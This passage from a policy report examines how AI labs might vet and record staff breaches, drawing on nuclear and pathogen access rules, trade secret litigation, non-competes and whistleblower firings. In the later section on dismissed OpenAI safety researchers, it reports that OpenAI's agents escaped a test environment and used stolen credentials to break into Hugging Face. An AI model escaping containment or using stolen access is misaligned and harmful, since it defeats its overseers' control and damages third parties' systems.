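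A flag in PADS may not keep a worker from getting a job at an Energy Department site. In *Unescorted access issues*, a discussion on a forum for nuclear workers, an anonymous contributor wrote that people with flags had found jobs at these sites. Nobody has verified this, but it is plausible because the NRC's access rule for power plants doesn't govern them.

### The Energy Department's annual review

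The Energy Department, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own, stricter rules for people who work with nuclear weapons or with significant amounts of weapons-usable material. Its Human Reliability Program requires a "Q" clearance, roughly equivalent to Top Secret. Each year a supervisor, a medical team, a manager and a security official review each worker again. Workers also take random drug and alcohol tests.

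A supervisor who sees a safety or security concern about a worker must remove them from the work immediately, before anyone has decided whether the concern is justified. The worker can contest a final loss of certification at a hearing. Some workers lose access temporarily only because of an illness or a new medicine. A record of lost access at AI labs would need to keep these cases separate from breaches, or a later employer might assume the worker had committed one.

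### FBI checks for work with dangerous pathogens

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Congress responded by restricting who could handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Select agents include the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the poison ricin. Under the eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a laboratory can't give anyone access to these agents until the federal government has approved that person.

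The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024. Universities and other academic bodies made up 36% of them, and companies 17%. The programme approves people after a "security risk assessment", in which the FBI searches electronic records. An approval lasts three years, and one assessment can support access at several institutions.

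The law bars anyone who counts as a "restricted person". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lists the grounds:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or being a fugitive
- unlawful drug use
- being in the United States unlawfully
- commitment to a mental institution, or an official finding that the person is a "mental defective"
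- nationality of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident, or acting for such a state
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- membership of a terrorist organisation, or acting for one

The U.S. Code also requires the FBI to look for people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Private AI labs cannot run that search.

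At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted people, about one for every 234 approvals. The number of restricted people identified each year had ranged from 10 to 30 since 2015.

| Reason for the bar, 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction for a serious crime | 6 |
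| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Official finding on mental health | 1 |
| Under indictment for a serious crime | 1 |

Four people appealed in 2024, and none succeeded. This may be because the FBI's records were right, as most grounds for barring someone are facts that are hard to dispute.

The small number of refusals can't show how well the check works. People who know the law bars them may never apply, and a refusal for an old conviction doesn't mean the person was planning an attack. The bars also don't cover conduct at work, so a researcher who took vials home and was never prosecuted would pass, as would the engineer who copied training code.

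### Bruce Ivins and the files nobody followed up

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. The FBI concluded that he had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. Some of his former colleagues continued to doubt his guilt.

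A federal judge allowed the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. In its 2010 report, the panel concluded that he already had a long history of mental disturbance when the Army hired him, and that this history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if officials had known about it. He had broken into sorority houses and stalked a woman he knew from university. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison another woman.

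The panel thought the Army could have discovered much of this. Ivins had hinted at psychiatric problems on medical forms and had signed releases that would have let officials obtain his records, but they didn't follow up. Congress introduced FBI checks after the letters, but Ivins kept his access to anthrax for several more years because he had no criminal conviction for a records search to find.

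The panel accepted the FBI's view that Ivins was guilty, and Saathoff had worked as a consultant to the FBI, so the panel's report adds little to the case against Ivins. Its criticism of the vetting doesn't depend on his guilt, because an employer shouldn't give a man who has planned a poisoning unsupervised access to anthrax. It is much less clear what rule would have kept him out without harming others. Most people with a psychiatric history are no danger to anyone, and scientists who expect treatment to cost them their access may avoid getting it.

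### The argument over a national reliability programme

After Ivins's death, the US government considered whether everyone who worked with select agents should join a national reliability programme, with psychological screening and continuous monitoring like those for people who work with nuclear weapons. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended against such a programme in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009).

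The board found too little evidence that such programmes identify people who will misuse pathogens. It also worried that intrusive checks would drive scientists away from research on vaccines and treatments, leaving the public less safe. It preferred to strengthen what institutions already did, through careful hiring, attentive managers and a culture in which colleagues raise concerns. It suggested shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk, so that the strictest measures applied only to the most dangerous agents.

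The Defense Department took a different view of its own laboratories, where it already ran a reliability programme for biological work. Supporters of stricter vetting point out that one insider with anthrax could kill far more people than the letters did. They can also reply that the demand for proof is impossible to meet, because attacks by scientists are too rare for anyone to measure whether a programme prevents them.

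The board's argument about prediction was sound, because malicious scientists are so rare that nearly everyone a psychological test flagged would be innocent. But the argument applies less well to the failures in Ivins's case. Reading files that an applicant has agreed to release, or asking a researcher's last lab whether they broke its rules, doesn't require knowing what a future attacker is like.

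As a compromise, HHS/CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created a "Tier 1" for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and required institutions that hold these agents to assess people before giving them access. By 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions held Tier 1 agents.

Each institution designs its own assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests checking work history, references and criminal records, and weighing good and bad information about the "whole person", much as clearance adjudicators do. Staff must have a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own. Drug tests and credit checks are optional, according to the programme's *FAQ*. Institutions must still obey federal, state and local employment and privacy laws.

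The Tier 1 rules give workers less protection than the nuclear rules do. The Federal Select Agent Program acknowledges that losing access can have "severe consequences" for a career, but only recommends that institutions consider an appeal process. If a university finds a scientist unsuitable, the scientist may have no right to an independent review.

They also do less to inform the next employer. When an institution ends anyone's access to a select agent, it must immediately notify the federal programme and give the reason. The government therefore learns more about a researcher dismissed for breaking safety rules than about one dismissed by an AI lab. But the programme has no published equivalent of PADS for the next laboratory to search. A 2004 version of the Department of Justice's *FD 961*, the form for the FBI check, had applicants agree that laboratories and employers could receive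 their results where relevant, which permits disclosure but doesn't require it.

Visiting trainees are a partial exception. A laboratory hosting a trainee for a short course can rely on checks by the trainee's home institution, and the programme urges the host to discuss any new adverse information with that institution before deciding. Two AI labs working on a joint project could do the same without building a register.

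### Two scientists from Winnipeg

In July 2019 Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg escorted out Xiangguo Qiu, an Ebola specialist, and her husband, the biologist Keding Cheng. It dismissed them in January 2021. According to documents the Canadian government released in 2024, the country's security service had concluded that Qiu hid close ties to Chinese institutions, shared scientific information with them and lied to investigators about it. The documents also contain allegations that Cheng broke security rules. Qiu denied much of this in interviews, and police had not charged either of them when the documents came out.

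*The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, reported in 2024 that both had moved to China and resumed scientific work, and that Qiu had worked with the University of Science and Technology of China. If the reports are right, losing their clearances in Canada did not end their careers.

A Canadian government laboratory would have found the revoked clearances at once, and a close ally might have learned of them by asking. A Chinese university had no duty to ask and no access to the file. It might not have cared anyway, since the connections that worried Canada could make a scientist more attractive to a Chinese employer. The record still helped keep the two scientists out of the Winnipeg laboratory, but they could take what they knew to another employer.

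An AI register would have the same limit. A record of breaches shared among American labs would not reach a lab in Beijing or an American start-up that had never joined. Losing access to every participating lab might also come too late to stop someone who intends to sell secrets to a foreign state.

### Licensed sites, listed materials and their AI equivalents

As in British finance, regulators can demand vetting and reports because employers need their permission to operate. A company can't run a power reactor without an NRC licence, and a laboratory can't legally hold anthrax without registering. AI labs need no such licence, so most features of the two systems would need another legal basis to apply to them.

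| Feature | What it depends on | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to vet staff and answer other plants | A licence to operate the reactor | A licence for frontier labs, or a law covering developers of models above a set capability |
| Rules for "unescorted access" | A defined area, or control over plant systems | Rules for anyone who can copy or alter protected weights without a second person's approval |
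| FBI check before access | An official list of pathogens and toxins | An official list of protected models, with a government check for people who can reach their weights |
| Notice to the government, with reasons, when access ends | Registration to hold listed agents | A duty to tell a regulator why someone lost access to a listed model |
| Shared record of denials | An agreement between operators, plus a legal duty to share | A similar agreement between labs, with a legal duty if they are to be compelled to answer |
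| Reasons, a review and a separate category for unresolved cases | Neither a licence nor a list | The same procedures, which labs could adopt now |

A list of protected models would be harder to maintain than a list of pathogens. Anthrax will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today, but a model that only one lab can build this year may have many equivalents next year. Officials would have to add and remove models constantly, and people might start or stop needing a check without changing jobs. A list based on what a model can do, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, would last longer than one based on computing power, but someone would have to test every new model against it.

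Such a list would do little to protect training methods, which researchers can carry in their heads. The select agent rules have the same gap, because they control who can handle a virus but not who knows how to grow it.

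## Trade secret law, non-competes and the freedom to change jobs

A nuclear plant must answer when another plant asks about a worker whose access it ended, but an AI lab has no such duty. A lab's main way to affect a former employee's job at a rival is to go to court. In September 2025, xAI won an order temporarily barring an engineer from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor. But judges in these cases look for stolen information rather than bad conduct in general. California, where most American frontier labs are based, also gives people a strong right to work for a competitor.

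### What a trade secret suit can do

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses it improperly. A court can award damages for the owner's losses and the other side's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. It can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. An injunction usually matters more than damages to the worker's next employer.

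The Act doesn't let a judge forbid someone to take a job. A judge can put conditions on the job, but only with evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because the person knows them.

In some states, under a theory called inevitable disclosure, a court can bar someone from a job they could hardly do without using a former employer's trade secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at a rival for several months, even though there was no proof he had taken any documents.

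California rejects this theory. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a California appeals court refused to adopt it in 2002 because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. A researcher who leaves a California lab knowing a valuable training method can therefore start at a rival the next day, as long as they don't disclose or use the method.

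### The order against Xuechen Li

xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August 2025, accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer-access law and committing fraud. The company said he had copied its entire code base to a personal account around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also alleged that he sold about $7 million of company shares three days before he quit. When xAI confronted him, it said, he admitted in writing that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks. A criminal lawyer was with him at the time, which makes a misunderstanding less likely, but this is still xAI's account and no court is known to have ruled on it.

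Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order five days later. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts so that experts could find and delete xAI's files. Until xAI confirmed that the files were gone, he could not have any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that his lawyer had conceded at the hearing that Lin would issue some kind of order.

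For a specialist in generative AI, the order came close to a ban on working. It was narrower than a non-compete because a judge had looked at evidence about one person and it would expire on 7 October unless extended. But xAI was responsible for confirming the deletion, and it had little reason to hurry after losing an engineer to a competitor.

OpenAI had offered Li a job on 28 July but withdrew the offer after he accepted. It isn't clear whether the reason was the order or the accusation. Either way, this is the clearest public example of one frontier lab's complaint keeping someone from working at another.

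Li also faced a criminal investigation. Beck Reed Riden reports that FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. He then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Lin ruled that he had to attend a sworn interview but could invoke the right question by question. Prosecutors could use any answers he gave, and xAI could ask the civil court to hold his silence against him.

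The case against Li seems unresolved. Lin scheduled a hearing for 2 December 2025 on whether to restrict him until trial, but its outcome is unclear. The FBI was still investigating in February 2026, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*. Prosecutors are not known to have charged him.

### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

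xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and accused Li and one other engineer of taking source code while they were in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI (2025) said in its formal answer that Li had never worked there, sent it any code or told it that he had any. The link its recruiter sent him led to documents about pay and benefits. Even on xAI's account, the other engineer had deleted his copy before leaving xAI. OpenAI added that it makes all new employees agree not to bring in confidential information from earlier jobs.

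Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that the complaint did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". It described what employees had done before they joined OpenAI. Courthouse News reports her reasoning that, if this were enough, a company could be liable whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from a previous job.

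xAI came back with a claim that OpenAI had encouraged a new hire to discuss his work at his old employer. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time for good. At most, the complaint described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the federal Act doesn't count as misappropriation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Lin regarded asking about past work as routine hiring. A ruling for xAI, she wrote, could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes the passage). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

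In an August brief asking the federal appeals court to reverse the dismissal, xAI argued that Lin had set an impossibly high standard, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). OpenAI wants xAI to pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, but OpenAI would have to show that xAI sued in bad faith, which courts seldom find. Apple has also brought a trade secrets suit against OpenAI.

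xAI's success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. Since he never started work there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used whatever he took. Had he started, proving use would still have been difficult, because nobody outside a lab can see which code or methods went into a model. Beck Reed Riden describe one way round this in a 2019 case about self-driving cars. A start-up had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a rival's employee left to join it, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently so fast. But frontier labs release improved models all the time, so a sudden advance is much weaker evidence of theft.

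Lin's rulings make it safer for a lab to question candidates about their last job, presumably including whether they broke any security rules there, but they also leave the lab with little legal reason to ask. An American hospital that doesn't search the national data bank is presumed to have known what was in it, but an AI lab that doesn't ask a new engineer about copied files can truthfully say it didn't know about them. A signed promise from the engineer not to bring any gives the lab some further protection.

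The litigation also shows how poorly labs share information once lawyers are involved. OpenAI says that before the suit, its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI exactly what the engineers had allegedly taken, so that OpenAI could check whether it had received any of it. It says xAI sued without replying. If so, OpenAI knew about an alleged breach by people it was hiring but lacked the details it needed to contain the damage.

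xAI's complaint also named several other former employees who had moved to OpenAI, without accusing them of taking anything. OpenAI asked the court to strike out those passages. Years from now, a recruiter searching court records may still find these people's names in a suit about stolen code.

### An injunction between data companies

In another case, a federal judge in California restricted a hiring company in April 2026, in a dispute between two firms that label data for AI developers. The preliminary injunction forbids the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying confidential information that they allegedly got by interviewing, and eventually hiring, one of the other firm's employees, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

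The facts resemble those of Scale AI's September 2025 suit against its rival Mercor, though it isn't confirmed that this is the same case. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale accused a former executive of downloading more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and sharing them with Mercor.

A job interview can still lead to an injunction if there is evidence that secrets were shared. Lin found that xAI's complaint lacked such evidence. The April injunction covers what the defendants do with the information, but it isn't reported to stop the employee from working for them.

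### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for stealing trade secrets, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge let the theft convictions stand.

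Each of those carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), so even a routine check against sanctions lists might now turn up a connection.

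Prosecutors say Ding began copying files about three years after he joined Google in May 2019. More than four years passed between the first copying and his sentencing, long enough for a researcher to work at several labs. A criminal conviction is the most reliable record of a breach a later employer could have, but it usually comes too late to affect the next hiring decision.

At the start of the trial, Ding's lawyer accused prosecutors of turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). "That is not a crime." The jury decided that Ding had also stolen trade secrets, but the lawyer was right about the principle. Most of the ways an employee at an AI lab can be dangerous would never give the lab a trade secret claim.

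### What these suits leave out

Trade secret law protects the owner's commercial advantage. It doesn't punish carelessness that exposes nothing to a competitor, or an act that endangers the public without taking or disclosing any secrets.

| What the employee did | Could the lab use trade secret law? |
|---|---|
| Copied training code to a personal drive | Yes, if it took reasonable steps to protect the code |
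| Memorised a training method and used it at a rival | In principle, but use is very hard to prove |
| Left an unlocked laptop on a train | Almost certainly not |
| Opened restricted files out of curiosity and took nothing | Probably not |
| Changed a chatbot's instructions without approval | No |
| Switched off the software monitoring a model | No |
| Skipped a required safety test | No |

Other laws cover some of these acts, but not reliably. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the main federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. Insiders are often entitled to use their lab's systems, so the federal law may not cover them either. California's computer crime law, which xAI used against Li, is broader and covers people who take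 or alter data without permission even if they were allowed to log in.

A lab could also sue for breach of contract when a worker ignores its safety rules. It would have to prove its losses, which is hard if a monitor was off for an hour and nothing happened. If the lab won, it would receive damages, but the worker's next employer would learn of the case only if it searched court records.

All of this depends on the old lab choosing to sue, and it has little reason to do so over a skipped safety test.

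### Non-competes and paid notice

A lab could avoid proving theft by making staff promise not to join a competitor for a set period. These clauses, called non-competes, have been void in California since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since January 2024, state law has also made it illegal for employers to put them in contracts or to try to enforce ones that workers signed in other states.

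Rules on non-competes vary elsewhere in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the ban before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Courts outside California can also be sceptical of non-competes. Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2026) describes a New York case in which the data company Palantir accused three former senior employees of launching a rival AI start-up while still working at Palantir. The judge barred them from recruiting Palantir's staff and using its confidential information, but found its non-competes "likely unenforceable".

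Britain is more permissive of non-competes. An English court will enforce one if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Employers there can also put a departing worker on "garden leave", paying them through a long notice period while keeping them away from work. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of six months for some British staff and as long as a year for some senior researchers, who stayed on the payroll. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their non-competes.

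A paid gap between jobs has security advantages. What a researcher knows goes out of date. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023, then after a year the field needs only about a third as much, and a method that was advanced when the researcher left may have become ordinary. The gap also gives the next lab time for proper checks, which it doesn't have when someone starts the day after leaving their old job.

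Garden leave applies to everyone with the clause in their contract, whether or not they broke a rule, so it gives the next employer no information about them. It also won't stop a thief who is willing to break a contract. A year away is a serious loss for a scientist in a field that moves this fast, even on full pay.

### The no-poaching case

Employers can also limit job changes by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. In September 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of promising not to cold-call each other's employees. In 2007, Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter.

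The Justice Department objected that the agreements went further than any real collaboration between the companies required, and the companies settled by promising to end them. Employees then sued for the pay rises they had missed, in a class action that covered about 64,000 people and added the film company Lucasfilm as a defendant. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. The other four offered $324.5 million, which the judge rejected as too low, and in 2015 she approved a settlement of $415 million.

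Any arrangement between frontier labs would now have to include Google. An agreement not to hire anyone a rival had dismissed for a breach would have a better purpose than the one in 2010, but it would still be an agreement between competitors about hiring. Antitrust law restricts such agreements and also limits the sharing of staff records.

### What moving between jobs does for an industry

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson made the best-known argument for California's approach in a 1999 article, *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*. He argued that Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston, because California's law had shaped the open culture that others credited for the Valley's success. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't, so Californian engineers moved often and took know-how with them, and firms built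 on each other's ideas. Any single company would prefer to keep its own staff while hiring everybody else's, but because the law stopped all of them from using non-competes to do this, the region as a whole gained.

This explanation is plausible, but the two places differed in many other ways. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested part of it and found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Mobility was similarly high in other Californian computer clusters, which suggests that state law mattered. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than workers elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

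Michigan provides a cleaner test of how non-competes affect job changes. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the state's old ban on them, apparently by accident, so the change wasn't a response to what inventors were doing. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to see when inventors began filing for a different company. They compared Michigan with states that still didn't enforce non-competes, and adjusted for how the car industry was doing. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The drop was larger for people with skills specific to one firm and for specialists in narrow technical fields.

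Specialists, including people who train frontier models, have few employers to choose from, so a clause that rules out competitors may rule out nearly all of those employers. But the study relies on patent records, which miss inventors who moved and patented nothing, and it covers the car-making state of Michigan in the 1980s. The case that mobility helps innovation is strong, but neither the study nor Gilson's argument shows whether people who move more steal more.

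### Leaving as a way to object

The strongest safety argument for free movement is that people who can easily get another job risk less by objecting. A researcher who thinks a model isn't ready for release can say so more bluntly if three other labs would hire them next week. The lab has to listen more carefully, because it may lose the researcher and perhaps their whole team.

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" there. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do similar work. A one-year non-compete would have forced him to choose between keeping quiet and giving up his research for that year. Anthropic might not exist in its present form if non-competes had bound its founders, who left OpenAI as a group, partly over disagreements about safety.

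A shared record of breaches could limit researchers' freedom to change jobs if former employers controlled it. A lab couldn't stop a researcher from leaving, but the researcher would know that an entry describing them as a security risk might keep them from getting any comparable job. The record would work like a non-compete that the researcher had never signed and no court had reviewed. Researchers who had argued with their managers would have the most to fear.

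Employees' freedom to change jobs doesn't always favour caution, however. OpenAI's board was meant to keep the company to its mission. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Their threat forced the board to give way, and Altman was back within days.

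Employees who resign over an objection also can no longer press it from inside the organisation. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about an organisation's decline may leave first instead of staying to fight it. After Leike resigned, OpenAI dissolved his team.

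## When the alleged breach is a warning: whistleblowers and retaliation

Some people who object to what their lab is doing resign, as Jan Leike did. Others stay and try to warn someone, and if they show confidential material to a person the lab hasn't approved, the lab can treat the warning as a breach. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and three more safety researchers in 2026, each time over how they had handled information. All four say the real reason was their safety work or their criticism. If labs shared a record of breaches, someone would have to decide whether such cases belonged in it.

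### Warnings, leaks, theft and disagreement

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law forbids an employer to punish. A report can qualify even if it turns out to be wrong. Whether it does usually depends on what it is about, who received it, and whether the person making it had reasonable grounds to believe it.

Leaking means giving confidential information to someone who isn't authorised to have it, such as a reporter. A leak can serve the public and still have no legal protection. Theft means taking information to benefit oneself or someone else, such as a new employer. Disagreement doesn't require information to leave the lab, and whistleblower laws often don't cover it, because a person who argues against a decision may not be reporting a violation or a danger.

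Suppose a researcher at a large California lab discovers that the lab skipped a safety test it had promised in its published safety policy. The legal position depends on what the researcher does next.

| What the researcher does | Likely status in California |
|---|---|
| Tells a manager, or uses the lab's anonymous reporting channel | Protected disclosure |
| Sends the evidence to the state attorney general | Protected disclosure |
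| Shows it to an outside safety organisation | Not clearly protected; a breach unless the lab allowed it |
| Gives it to a reporter | Leak, generally unprotected |
| Takes the lab's test methods to a rival | Theft |
| Argues in a meeting that the release date is too early | Disagreement, unprotected unless it also reports a violation or a serious danger |

The Defend Trade Secrets Act makes a similar distinction. It gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers.

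Many safety staff routinely compare methods with researchers at other labs, universities and non-profit evaluators. They therefore have more opportunities than most engineers to break a confidentiality rule, or to be accused of breaking one.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and the document he shared

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI. The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking. Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Most of what is public about the firing comes from him, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* (2024) introduced his account with the qualifier "at least according to Leopold".

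He said he had warned in an internal memo that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights and key methods. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some members of the board. He said the company then gave him a formal warning for doing so, and later told him that the memo was a major reason it had fired him rather than warning him again.

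The alleged leak was a different document. Aschenbrenner said it contained his ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, and that he had removed anything sensitive before sharing it with three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because OpenAI had already publicly discussed a similar timetable. He also said that sharing such drafts was normal at the company.

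OpenAI disputed the link to the memo. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of the company's security.

In both accounts, he raised concerns about security, and he says he sent a document outside the company. The accounts differ on why OpenAI fired him. He could have been right about security and still have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more harshly because the memo had annoyed its leaders. Finding out would require knowing whether OpenAI had dismissed other people who shared similar drafts, and the company has not published anything that would settle this.

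Aschenbrenner started an investment firm instead of joining another frontier lab. Izmailov later worked as a researcher at Anthropic, so the allegation of leaking didn't keep him out of the industry.

### Three researchers and an outside investigation

The 2026 dispute came after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July and brought in METR, the evaluation group, to investigate. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people: Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The company said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini,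 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

Korbak wrote on X, "Talking to METR was my job." He says the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He says it didn't tell him which messages it objected to.

Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that humans can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice dangerous plans. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that he kept his managers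 informed, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

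The three sent the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published it on 8 October. They also denied being the source for The Information's 1 September article about OpenAI's Astra model, and said the leak had harmed their efforts to stop companies building models that nobody can monitor. They wrote that a rumour was circulating about a memo to the board, but that OpenAI had never asked them about it.

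OpenAI replied the next day that it had parted ways with the three researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also supplied a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to give outside auditors access. METR declined to comment.

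OpenAI's case is hard to assess because the company hasn't published its evidence. It may have good reasons, such as protecting the secrets at issue or the privacy of former employees. Safety researchers can also leak valuable information, and good intentions don't make a leak harmless. Several violations would also be more serious than the one mistaken click Wang describes. But the researchers gave details that OpenAI could contradict, and its public replies have mostly been general. The three reportedly exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher, but that doesn't settle the matter.

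The timing is somewhat suspicious. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed two people who had helped outsiders investigate an embarrassing failure. But those two had also been handling unusually sensitive information under rules that, by their own account, the company was still writing, so an honest investigation might have looked at them first.

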